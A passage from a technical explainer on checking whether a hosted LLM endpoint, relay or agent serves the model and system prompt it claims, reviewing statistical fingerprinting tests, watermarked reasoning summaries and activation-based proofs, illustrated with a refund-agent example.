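The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, let *Y* and *Y*′ be random replies from the reference, and *Z* and *Z*′ random replies from the endpoint. Then

MMD = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2·E[k(Y, Z)]

and the test averages this over the prompts. The function *k*, called a kernel, measures how similar two replies are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token:

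k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = zᵢ}

where *i* runs from 1 to the maximum length and 1{ } equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The structure is that of Stability Monitor's energy distance, with similarity in place of distance.

Suppose a prompt asks for a two-word decision on a refund, and each word is one token. The reference returns "refund approved" half the time and "refund denied" the other half, while the endpoint always returns "refund approved". On average, two reference replies match in 1.5 positions, two endpoint replies match in 2, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply match in 1.5. The MMD is 1.5 + 2 − 2 × 1.5, or 0.5.

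Because this kernel compares one position at a time, it can miss differences in how words combine. If the reference alternates between "approve refund" and "deny credit", and the endpoint alternates between "approve credit" and "deny refund", both use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is 0. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter kernels need far more data. For instance, a kernel that counts only identical replies finds almost no matches among a few hundred long texts.

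At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies of a model and copies that add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their text. It had much less power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit weights. More than half the time, it detected a Llama model that had been through one round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

Those figures come from comparing tokens. Most hosts return plain text, so a tester usually has to compare characters, which weakens the test. The character-based test still detected every swap between model families. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. The test's power was 75% for Llama-3.1 8B against Llama-3.1 70B, the substitution that would save the refund agent's host the most money. Cai and colleagues had less success with 8-bit copies of smaller models, where the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close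 to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

### The Llama endpoints of 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. They couldn't know which precision an honest provider would use, so they compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. The tests used a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it.

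Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed on at least one kind of prompt. Perplexity ran four of them, Amazon Bedrock three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each. The rule for failing an endpoint was so strict that chance can't explain this many failures. The most expensive single test cost $0.93.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also varied less than the genuine model's. In the study's printed samples, all of Perplexity's continuations of a text about a horror-film book name the same publisher and year, while the genuine model's differ.

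These results don't establish why an endpoint differed. Quantization, a caching system or a mistake in the sampling code could each cause a failure even with the right weights loaded. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider learned of the work before publication. The results describe services from more than two years ago and are poor evidence about those companies today, but they showed that the name of an open model didn't guarantee its behaviour.

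### Ranking each reply against a local copy

Model Equality Testing needs several replies to every prompt. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one, so a tester can use a hundred different prompts taken from real users. In exchange, the tester has to run the genuine model on its own hardware:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once.
2. Run the genuine model on each prompt 100 times.
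3. Score every reply by how unusual its tokens are for the genuine model.
4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores.
5. Check whether these positions are spread evenly.

The score in the third step is the log-rank, which is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A token's rank is its place in the genuine model's whole vocabulary, ordered from most to least probable at that point in the reply. A reply that uses the most probable token at every point scores 0.

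For *m* local replies, the position is

r = (a + U·b) / m

where *a* is the number of local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, *b* is the number that tie with it, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If 62 local replies score lower and 4 tie, *r* falls at random between 0.62 and 0.66.

If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so every position is equally likely. Another model tends to choose tokens that the genuine one ranks low, which pushes the positions towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With the *n* positions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

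ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*th position would fall if the spacing were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods while varying the share of requests that went to a quantized copy of each model. This table gives the power averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%.

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD test | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD test |
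|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

The tests ran at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a power of 5% means the test detected nothing. An operator worried about 8-bit serving can't rely on either method at this budget.

The two tests mostly agreed on commercial endpoints, except for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test flagged in every trial and the rank test flagged in 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character one place to the left and disrupted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

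### One-word answers

Both methods are hard to use on closed models because nobody outside the developer can run the weights. Bruckner's method needs only a trusted endpoint and very short replies. It relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

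The full set has ten such tasks, including colours, cities and a coin flip, in each of four languages. This gives 40 prompts. The tester collects up to 30 one-word answers to each and compares the frequencies *P* from the reference with the frequencies *Q* from the endpoint by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. If one model always outputs "heads" and another outputs it half the time, the divergence is about 0.31. The tester averages the divergence over the prompts and accepts the endpoint's claimed identity if the average is below a threshold.

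Bruckner tried this on 165 models through OpenRouter, for a total of $34.44. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of wrong ones. With 240 requests (16 prompts, 15 answers each), the rate was 9.5%.

An error rate of 7.3% is too high for an automatic decision. If 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 72 that serve the right one, so only one in nine flagged endpoints would actually be serving the wrong model. The test works better as a cheap screen before a more careful test.

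The figure is also somewhat inflated because Bruckner represented a genuine match by splitting one model's answers, all from the same collection, into two halves. When the reference came from a different host of the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the two hosts' answers differed more than those of some unrelated models. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer.

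Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

### When only some calls go elsewhere

A host can send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this for a random 10% of requests, the probability that *n* independent test requests all reach the genuine model is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 requests.

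| Share of calls substituted | Requests for a 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the host decides separately for each request which model serves it. Anthropic's sticky routing and OpenAI's account-level checks on Codex didn't work that way. If a host routes whole accounts, 29 requests from one account may all reach the substitute or all miss it, and a test from a separate account can't show which model serves the agent's traffic.

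Even if some requests reach the substitute, the tester may not detect it. On average, about 3 of the 29 replies would come from the cheaper model, but the tester wouldn't know which ones, and each might be a sentence that the genuine model could easily have written.

If only a share ρ of replies comes from the substitute, every difference in word frequency is multiplied by ρ. The MMD is built from squared differences, so it is multiplied by ρ². In the two-word refund example, complete substitution gave an MMD of 0.5. With 10% substitution it would be 0.005, which is easy to mistake for variation between samples.

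### Allowing for honest differences

An honest host may also differ from the reference because it chooses its own default temperature, penalizes repeated words or inserts a system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution that tolerates such choices. It relies on the observation that a host's settings shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that stand out from the rest.

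The tester sends 200 different prompts once each and runs the genuine model locally to score the replies. The surprisal of a token is minus its log probability. For each token, the test subtracts the average surprisal that the model expects at that point. It then adds up the results for the whole reply and divides by their standard deviation:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is its expected value and σₜ² its variance.

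The refund agent's choice among four possible moves is a one-token example. At temperature 1, the expected surprisal is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.75. Looking up the order has a surprisal of 0.45, which gives a *z* of −0.7. Denying the refund has a surprisal of 3.95, which gives a *z* of 4.0. The genuine model denies the refund 1.9% of the time, so one denial doesn't prove substitution, but a batch with many denials is suspicious.

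The rest of the procedure deals with the host's unknown settings:

1. Find the temperature at which the *z* values of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to 0. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings cause.
2. Count the replies whose *z* is still above 3.
3. Simulate honest hosts by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, and find the count that each exceeds in only 5% of batches.
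4. Flag the endpoint if its count is above the largest of these limits.

For short Qwen replies, the test allowed up to 7 out of 200 to stand out. If a host uses another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies will come from that model, and roughly 8 of those must stand out before the test flags the host.

Mei and colleagues checked for false alarms on 26 endpoints of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B that they classed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. They based the classification on the hosts' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so it is partly an assumption, although a host that often substituted another model would probably have shown up as an outlier. When the simulated configurations didn't include the penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

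Power was measured by mixing real replies from cheaper models into replies from the genuine model. The table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B when 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute.

| Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
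| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

For Gemma, the power was at least 89% in every case. The previous release of the same model is the hardest to detect. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. An operator whose host passes this test still can't rule out that the host is serving a slightly older version.

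Once calibrated, the test takes two to eight minutes on one GPU and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. In the same study, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in short replies. Their thresholds also had to allow for every honest configuration, but they have no step that first removes the effect of temperature. The developers of a rival method produced these results and gave the MMD test only two replies per prompt, though a separate check with ten also detected nothing.

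### Testing a relay against the official API

A relay is a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' models, so it could substitute a closed model as easily as an open one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues published a test that takes its reference from the developer's official API. Like Bruckner, they ask models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Their test gives a p-value instead of just a distance.

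The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from the official API and stores them. An audit then takes 50 answers to each prompt from the relay, 250 requests in all. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often each answer occurs in the two sets. The last step combines the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent becomes very large when a p-value is close to 0. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One prompt on which the models differ clearly is therefore enough to detect a difference, even if the other four show none.

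Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with one model in each pair serving every request meant for the other. For the four models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. That average covers fifteen substitutes and only one honest endpoint for each model, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and a stored reference cost at most $0.96.

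A relay can also fail the test because of its settings. In a separate experiment, the relay served the right model but changed other settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as an added neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly or in JSON. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large changes, such as an added persona. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the relay doesn't behave like the official API, but the operator has to ask about the relay's settings before accusing it of substituting the model.

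The stored answers can also help identify a substitute. The tester calculates which candidate model, serving what share of requests in place of the genuine one, would make the relay's answers most probable. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the estimated share was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by 3 points with 1,000. These simulations drew from the stored answers and kept the share constant, so errors on a live relay would probably be larger.

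### Marked reasoning summaries

Some providers show a short summary of a model's reasoning next to its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) hides a mark in these summaries, which requires the provider's cooperation. Before deployment, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries and leaves its answers unchanged.

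To check a summary later, the auditor counts how many of its tokens belong to the claimed model's secret set and compares the count with the usual number for a summary of that length. The auditor needs only the summary, the claimed model name and the secret key.

In tests on four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, at a 1% false alarm rate, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. Average detection fell to 79% when another program translated the mathematics summaries into a second language and back, because this replaces many of the marked words.

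This method works on a single response, unlike the statistical tests of endpoints. But it certifies only the summary. If one model makes the refund decision and another writes the explanation, a valid mark on the explanation doesn't show which model made the decision.

### Where the reference comes from

For an open model, the operator can download the weights and run them itself, or pay someone it trusts to do so. A 70-billion-parameter model needs expensive hardware, but only while the operator collects the reference outputs. The weights have a published hash or at least a public source, so other people can repeat the test.

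A closed model is available only from its developer or a cloud company that the developer has licensed. Anyone who tests a relay against OpenAI's official API therefore assumes that the official API serves the model it names. If OpenAI sent some of its official traffic to a smaller model, the reference answers would include some from that model, and a relay that forwarded every request to OpenAI would still pass.

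The same test can't verify the official endpoint, because the tester would be comparing the endpoint with itself. Agreement between the two samples would show only that the endpoint behaved consistently while the tester collected them. When Codex users received GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, the official service itself had switched models, and the evidence came from the model field.

Comparing two official channels is slightly better. Bruckner found a divergence of 0.39 between GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI directly, close to the 0.46 typical of two unrelated models. Such a gap shows that the channels behave differently, but not which of them, if either, serves the model as OpenAI first released it.

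Reference answers also go out of date. If the developer updates an alias, answers from a relay that forwards requests correctly will stop matching those stored last month. The operator should collect reference answers from a dated snapshot where one exists, and collect them again after any alarm before drawing conclusions.

### What each test assumes about the provider

| Test | Source of the reference | What the provider must supply | Main assumption about the provider |
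|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Answers from known models | Text | It serves one of the known models or something close to it |
| Model Equality Testing | Genuine weights or a trusted endpoint | Several replies per prompt | Its decoding settings match the reference |
| Rank-based test | Genuine model run locally | One reply per prompt | Its decoding settings match the reference |
| One-word answers | Trusted endpoint | One-word replies without hidden reasoning | Its serving system changes the answers only slightly |
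| API-TAIL | Genuine model run locally | One reply per prompt | Its settings resemble one of the simulated configurations |
| Relay test | Official API | Short answers from a fixed list | It passes on the operator's settings unchanged |
| Marked summaries | Auditor's secret key | Cooperation and reasoning summaries | The same model writes the summary and the answer |

All of these except the marked summaries work without the provider's help, but they assume that the provider treats test queries like any other traffic. A dishonest provider may handle them differently or imitate a model's fingerprint, so passing is much stronger evidence against carelessness than against fraud.

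The best test for the refund agent depends mostly on who could have substituted the model. For an open model on a rented endpoint, API-TAIL fits best because the operator can get the weights but doesn't know the host's settings. For a closed model bought through a reseller, the relay test costs a few cents and checks the reseller, which has the most to gain from a substitution. If the operator buys a closed model directly from its developer, then without the developer's cooperation none of these tests can confirm that the endpoint serves the named model. The operator can only watch for changes, unless the developer offers a proof tied to the response, such as hardware attestation.

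## What outputs reveal about the system prompt

An operator can hash its own system prompt, but a customer who writes to the refund agent sees only the replies, as does an outside auditor unless the operator shares the prompt. Publishing the prompt doesn't solve this, as the Grok case showed. The replies are the only evidence that outsiders can collect on their own.

### How a prompt changes the replies

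A model's score for each possible next token depends on its weights and on all the text it receives, including the system prompt. In the earlier example with four possible moves, suppose the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt about passing claims for broken goods to a human, and this raises the score for escalating by 1.5. The odds of escalating rather than looking up the order then rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5.

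| Next move | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Escalate | 20.2% | 53.1% |
| Ask to clarify | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Deny | 1.9% | 1.1% |

An outsider who collects enough replies can detect this shift but can't tell from the percentages what caused it. New weights that raised the same score by 1.5 would produce the same table. A test for a shared prompt therefore works best when the tester already knows that the model is the same.

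### Linking two conversations to one prompt

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to identify both the model and the system prompt from ordinary conversation. They wrote 20 system prompts with different personalities, such as "concise" and "motivational coach", and added four variants each for five of them, making 40 in total. They gave each of six base models every prompt in turn and had a small Qwen model chat with it on 70 topics, such as returning a damaged item. This produced 240,000 labelled conversations.

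A simple classifier identified the base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns, using word frequencies, word fragments and features such as punctuation and sentence length. It chose among only six models, so it would have assigned any other model to one of those six. The study also doesn't mention excluding any prompts from the classifier's training, so accuracy on an unfamiliar prompt could be lower.

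Prompts were harder to identify. When the classifier chose between two prompts, its average accuracy ranged from 78% to 97%, depending on the base model. With all 20 original prompts as candidates, guessing would score 5%. The best result was 63% on GPT-4o mini, and on three of the six models no method exceeded 21%.

This approach also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt. An auditor would have to know the candidate prompts in advance and collect new data whenever an operator revised one. White and colleagues consider this infeasible for prompts in real use.

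In their alternative, a neural network reads the agent's side of two conversations together and estimates the probability that both came from the same agent, without trying to name the prompt. They trained it on pairs from 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Both conversations in a pair had the same topic and base model, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising the topic or the model. To compare two agents with more evidence, they took a majority vote across several pairs.

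The error rates below follow from the study's published accuracy figures.

| Conversations per agent | AUC | Same prompt judged different | Different prompts judged the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 25% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 12% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 8% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 1% | 41% |

For an auditor looking for a silent change, the third column is the false-alarm rate and the fourth is the share of changes missed. Extra conversations almost eliminate false alarms, but a simple majority vote still misses about two changes in five. The auditor can miss fewer changes by requiring more than a simple majority before accepting that the prompt is the same.

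The paper's recommendations conflict, so it is unclear how well a stricter threshold works. With 50 conversations, one table implies 5% missed changes and 4% false alarms, while another implies 7% and 24%. The second pair of figures fits the reported AUC better.

The test also worked on five airlines' public chatbots. Before running it, the researchers removed airline names and each conversation's first message, and randomised the flight details. The AUC was 0.87 with single comparisons and 0.93 with 50. But the airlines may have used different models and tools as well as different prompts, so this result shows that an outsider can link conversations to the same service, not necessarily to the same prompt.

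### Comparing answers to fixed questions

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied a related problem in August 2026. They wanted the owner of a stolen prompt to be able to recognise a copy in someone else's product. The owner sends the same questions to the original, to the suspected copy and to a model with an unrelated prompt from the same field. An embedding model turns the replies into vectors, and the test averages the vectors for each question. For question *k*, the test statistic is

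δₖ = cos(μₖ, μₖ*) − cos(μₖ, μₖᵘ)

where μₖ is the original's average vector, μₖ* the suspect's and μₖᵘ the unrelated prompt's. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In one experiment with general-knowledge questions, the copy's average similarity to the original was 0.937 and the unrelated prompt's was about 0.846, a gap of 0.091. The subtraction is necessary because two agents that answer a factual question correctly will sound alike whatever their prompts are.

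The study covered four models and eight tasks, with 250 questions per task. Each task had an original prompt, a paraphrase that served as the copy and an unrelated prompt. The researchers collected three replies per question and tested every pairing of models, for a total of 288,000 replies.

On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the similarity of the replies. It explained 42.9% for mathematical word problems, where prompts can produce different styles of reasoning, but only 1.7% for general-knowledge questions, many of which have one standard answer. (These figures leave out the contract task, where a loading error had supplied the wrong documents.)

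This table gives the AUC for some of the tasks when the original and the copy used the same model.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.893 | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.654 |
| Sentiment | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.793 |
| Medical questions | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.671 |
| Word problems | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| News summaries | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.783 | 0.988 |
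| Average of all eight tasks | 0.967 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.796 |

The overall average was 0.876 on the same model and 0.725 across different models. Some cross-model comparisons failed completely on the sentiment task, where replies were often shorter than 50 tokens. An auditor would therefore find it harder to recognise an operator's old prompt after the operator switched models.

Chen and colleagues recommend sending 25 questions and declaring a copy if more than half of the gaps are positive. They calculate a detection rate above 99.9% but don't report a false-positive rate. They do report that the gap averages about zero when the suspect's prompt is unrelated. If positive and negative gaps are equally likely in that case, the rule would wrongly declare a copy about half the time.

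Requiring at least 18 positive gaps out of 25 would lower the false-alarm rate to about 2%. The detection rate would fall to about 85%, given that 78.6% of gaps were positive for real copies. Both figures assume that results are independent across questions, which is optimistic for questions about the same subject.

### Detecting a one-sentence edit

Neither study tested whether its method can detect a change to one sentence of a policy. In the closest experiment, White and colleagues removed the middle three sentences from five-sentence prompts. Even with labelled conversations from both versions, the classifier told them apart less than 80% of the time. Its accuracy reached nearly 99% when the variant was a summary of at most two sentences. White and colleagues' test for unseen prompts only had to separate entirely different personalities.

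Chen and colleagues designed their method to ignore small edits, because a thief could make them to disguise a copy. It still detected copies that another model had completely rewritten, with an AUC of at least 0.889 on every task tested. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers about whether one statement follows from another. The same sentence made almost no difference on general-knowledge questions.

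One sentence in a system prompt can change the replies a lot if it affects the style of every answer. But raising a refund agent's limit from $50 to $500 should change only conversations about amounts in that range, and the style can stay the same. A general comparison of 50 conversations might include no conversations about those amounts.

An auditor with a test account can check the rule with a $100 order. The agent should ask a human under the approved prompt and issue the refund under the altered one. A few repetitions would probably be enough, but the auditor has to know the rule and have a test case for it. The operator can instead compare the prompt's hash, which takes less work and covers every sentence.

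### When a prompt makes the same model look different

A system prompt changes a model's replies, so it can also cause a test to report wrongly that the model itself has changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured this effect in five open models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by comparing each model's replies under three short system messages with its replies without one. The weights never changed, so every alarm in this table is false.

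| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Adapted LLMmap | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

The first three tests compare text. The researchers adapted LLMmap to compare two sets of answers. The last column shows their own test, which offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as different ways to create a calendar entry, and counts how often it picks each one. A full run repeats each of 20 such tasks 50 times and costs less than $1. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself.

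Fifteen comparisons on very small models are too few to give precise error rates, and the tool-choice test's developers ran the comparison themselves. An agent's real prompt can also be much longer than 50 tokens, so the tool-choice test might do worse in practice. But if a single space can make a text test report a different model, an operator shouldn't compare its full agent's replies with the bare model's.

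Real endpoints show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested nine open-model endpoints on OpenRouter. Five reported extra input tokens, a sign of added instructions. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, while the tool-choice test flagged only the one with the most extra tokens (25). Nobody outside the hosts knows whether the models were genuine, so these results don't show which test was right. Added instructions could also explain why some of the Llama endpoints tested in 2024 failed.

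A classifier can tolerate more interference because it only has to find the closest candidate. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identified seven models inside four agent programs by their answers to multiple-choice questions about preferences. With ten answers, it identified Claude Sonnet 5 correctly every time inside Hermes, but only 67.1% of the time inside OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices. With 30 answers, accuracy inside OpenClaw rose to 96.5%.

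The task can have a similar effect. In a neutral setting, the model MiniMax-M3 most often chose a dinosaur as a museum exhibit, but when the agent was looking up flights, nine of its ten choices related to space. Other questions were less affected, so combining ten of them still identified the model 94.1% of the time.

### Testing the endpoint and the agent separately

These results lead to a practical rule: test the bare endpoint and the full agent separately, and compare each with its own baseline.

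To test the bare endpoint, the operator sends a short fixed request with the agent's usual model ID, but without the operator's own system prompt or tools. Lightweight tests for changes, such as logprob tracking, work well here. The request must be byte-for-byte identical each time.

To test the full agent, the operator runs a fixed set of conversations through the same route as customer requests, using a test account so that no real money moves. The set should include a case for each important rule, such as the $100 refund, and the operator should repeat each case several times. The test orders and dates also have to stay the same, because changing them could change the replies even if the agent hasn't changed.

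Each pair of results suggests where to look:

| Bare endpoint | Full agent | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change large enough for these tests to detect |
| Same | Changed | A change to the prompt, tools, retrieved data or agent framework, or a provider change that affects only requests like the agent's |
| Changed | Same | A model or serving change that the agent's test cases don't reveal, or an agent whose requests take a different route |
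| Changed | Changed | Probably a change to the model or serving system, though the operator's own layers may have changed too |

When only the full agent has changed, the operator should first check the agent's hashes. If they match, the provider may still have changed the instructions it adds to requests with tools. To test for this, the operator can send the approved prompt and tool definitions straight to the endpoint with the same short test and compare the result with an earlier run of that combination. If the results also match, the cause is more likely to be the agent's code, tools or retrieved data.

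When only the bare endpoint has changed, the operator should compare the model names in the two sets of responses. A fallback or a gateway may be sending the agent's requests to a different model from the one that answers the test.

Likewise, an operator that compares its agent with a genuine copy of the model, instead of an earlier baseline, needs to give the copy the same system prompt, tools and settings. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a way to identify a host's software and hardware from text replies, also assumes that the tester knows the deployed model and its system prompt.

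A customer can test only the full agent. If its replies change, the customer has reason to question the operator but can't tell whether the prompt or the model changed. An auditor can buy access to the same endpoint and independently test the model without the agent's system prompt, although a provider that routes requests by account may serve the auditor and the operator differently.

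## Proving which model produced a single response

Tests of an endpoint or a whole agent describe its behavior over a period. An operator that has to show which model approved the refund for order A173 needs evidence tied to that call. A verifier can rerun the call on its own copy of the weights, check a report signed by the server's hardware, or check a mathematical proof that the provider attaches to the reply. Each method requires either that the provider supply more than text or that someone outside the provider have the weights.

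### Recomputing the reply with known weights

Rounding differences between servers mean that a rerun rarely matches the original bit for bit, so a verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its scores. They use the last layer's activations, which depend on the weights and on all the text the model has received:

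1. The host records the 128 largest activations once for the prompt and again after every 32 new tokens.
2. It packs each set into 258 bytes and keeps these traces with the reply.
3. The verifier feeds the full prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass.
4. It finds its own 128 largest activations at the same points and compares them with the host's.

The method ignores small activations because rounding disturbs them most.

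The host packs the activations into a polynomial. Suppose it recorded only two activations, at positions 5 and 12, with values 20 and 41. The line *y* = 5 + 3*x* passes through both points, so the host can store 5 and 3 and leave out the positions. The verifier then evaluates the line at the positions of its own largest activations. Positions 5 and 12 give 20 and 41 again, while a wrong position such as 9 gives 32, which probably won't match the verifier's value there. With 128 activations, the line becomes a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each.

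A 64-token reply needs two traces plus one for the prompt, 774 bytes in total. Long replies need about 8 bytes of storage per token.

The models in the main tests hold their activations in bf16, a 16-bit format with an exponent, which sets a number's size, and a mantissa, which contains its digits. The verifier accepts a trace if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close wherever the exponents agree. The worst honest cases and the best dishonest ones were far apart:

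| Difference between host and verifier | Mismatched exponents, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention step | At most 28 |
| Added system prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method therefore made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the threshold of 38 after studying the same error statistics, so the method's error rate on new hardware could be higher. They also warn that small edits to a prompt are harder to detect. The added prompts in the table gave the model a new task, such as praising tacos in every reply. An edit that raises a refund limit from $50 to $500 might stay under the threshold. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit serving is also small.

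Checking is quick because the verifier processes all the tokens at once, while the host had to generate them one by one. In a comparison on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, recording took the host 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of untrusted computers. Its verifiers could audit replies up to 100 times faster than those computers generated them. They could also check only a random sample, because the computers' owners didn't know which replies would count towards their reward or penalty.

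A matching trace shows that the named model processed the reply, but another model may have written it. A host could let a cheap model decide the refund, then run the finished text through the genuine model once to get a valid trace. This might save the host money, because a single pass over finished text often runs three to five times faster than generation, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in *DiFR*. They argue that the host would gain little, however, because it still has to run the genuine model.

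### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the host chose each token. Most serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. For scores *z*ᵢ, temperature *T* and random numbers *g*ᵢ, the verifier's choice is

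v = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ)

and its measure of the host's token *h* is the gap between the two totals:

δ = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_h + T·g_h)

Here is one possible draw for the refund agent's four moves at temperature 1:

| Next move | Score | Random number | Total | Gap if the host chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 | 0.02 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.27 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 1.92 |
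| Deny | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 2.82 |

The verifier expects the agent to escalate. If the host returned a lookup instead, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02, but it couldn't plausibly explain a denial. Without the seed, the verifier couldn't prove anything from a single denial.

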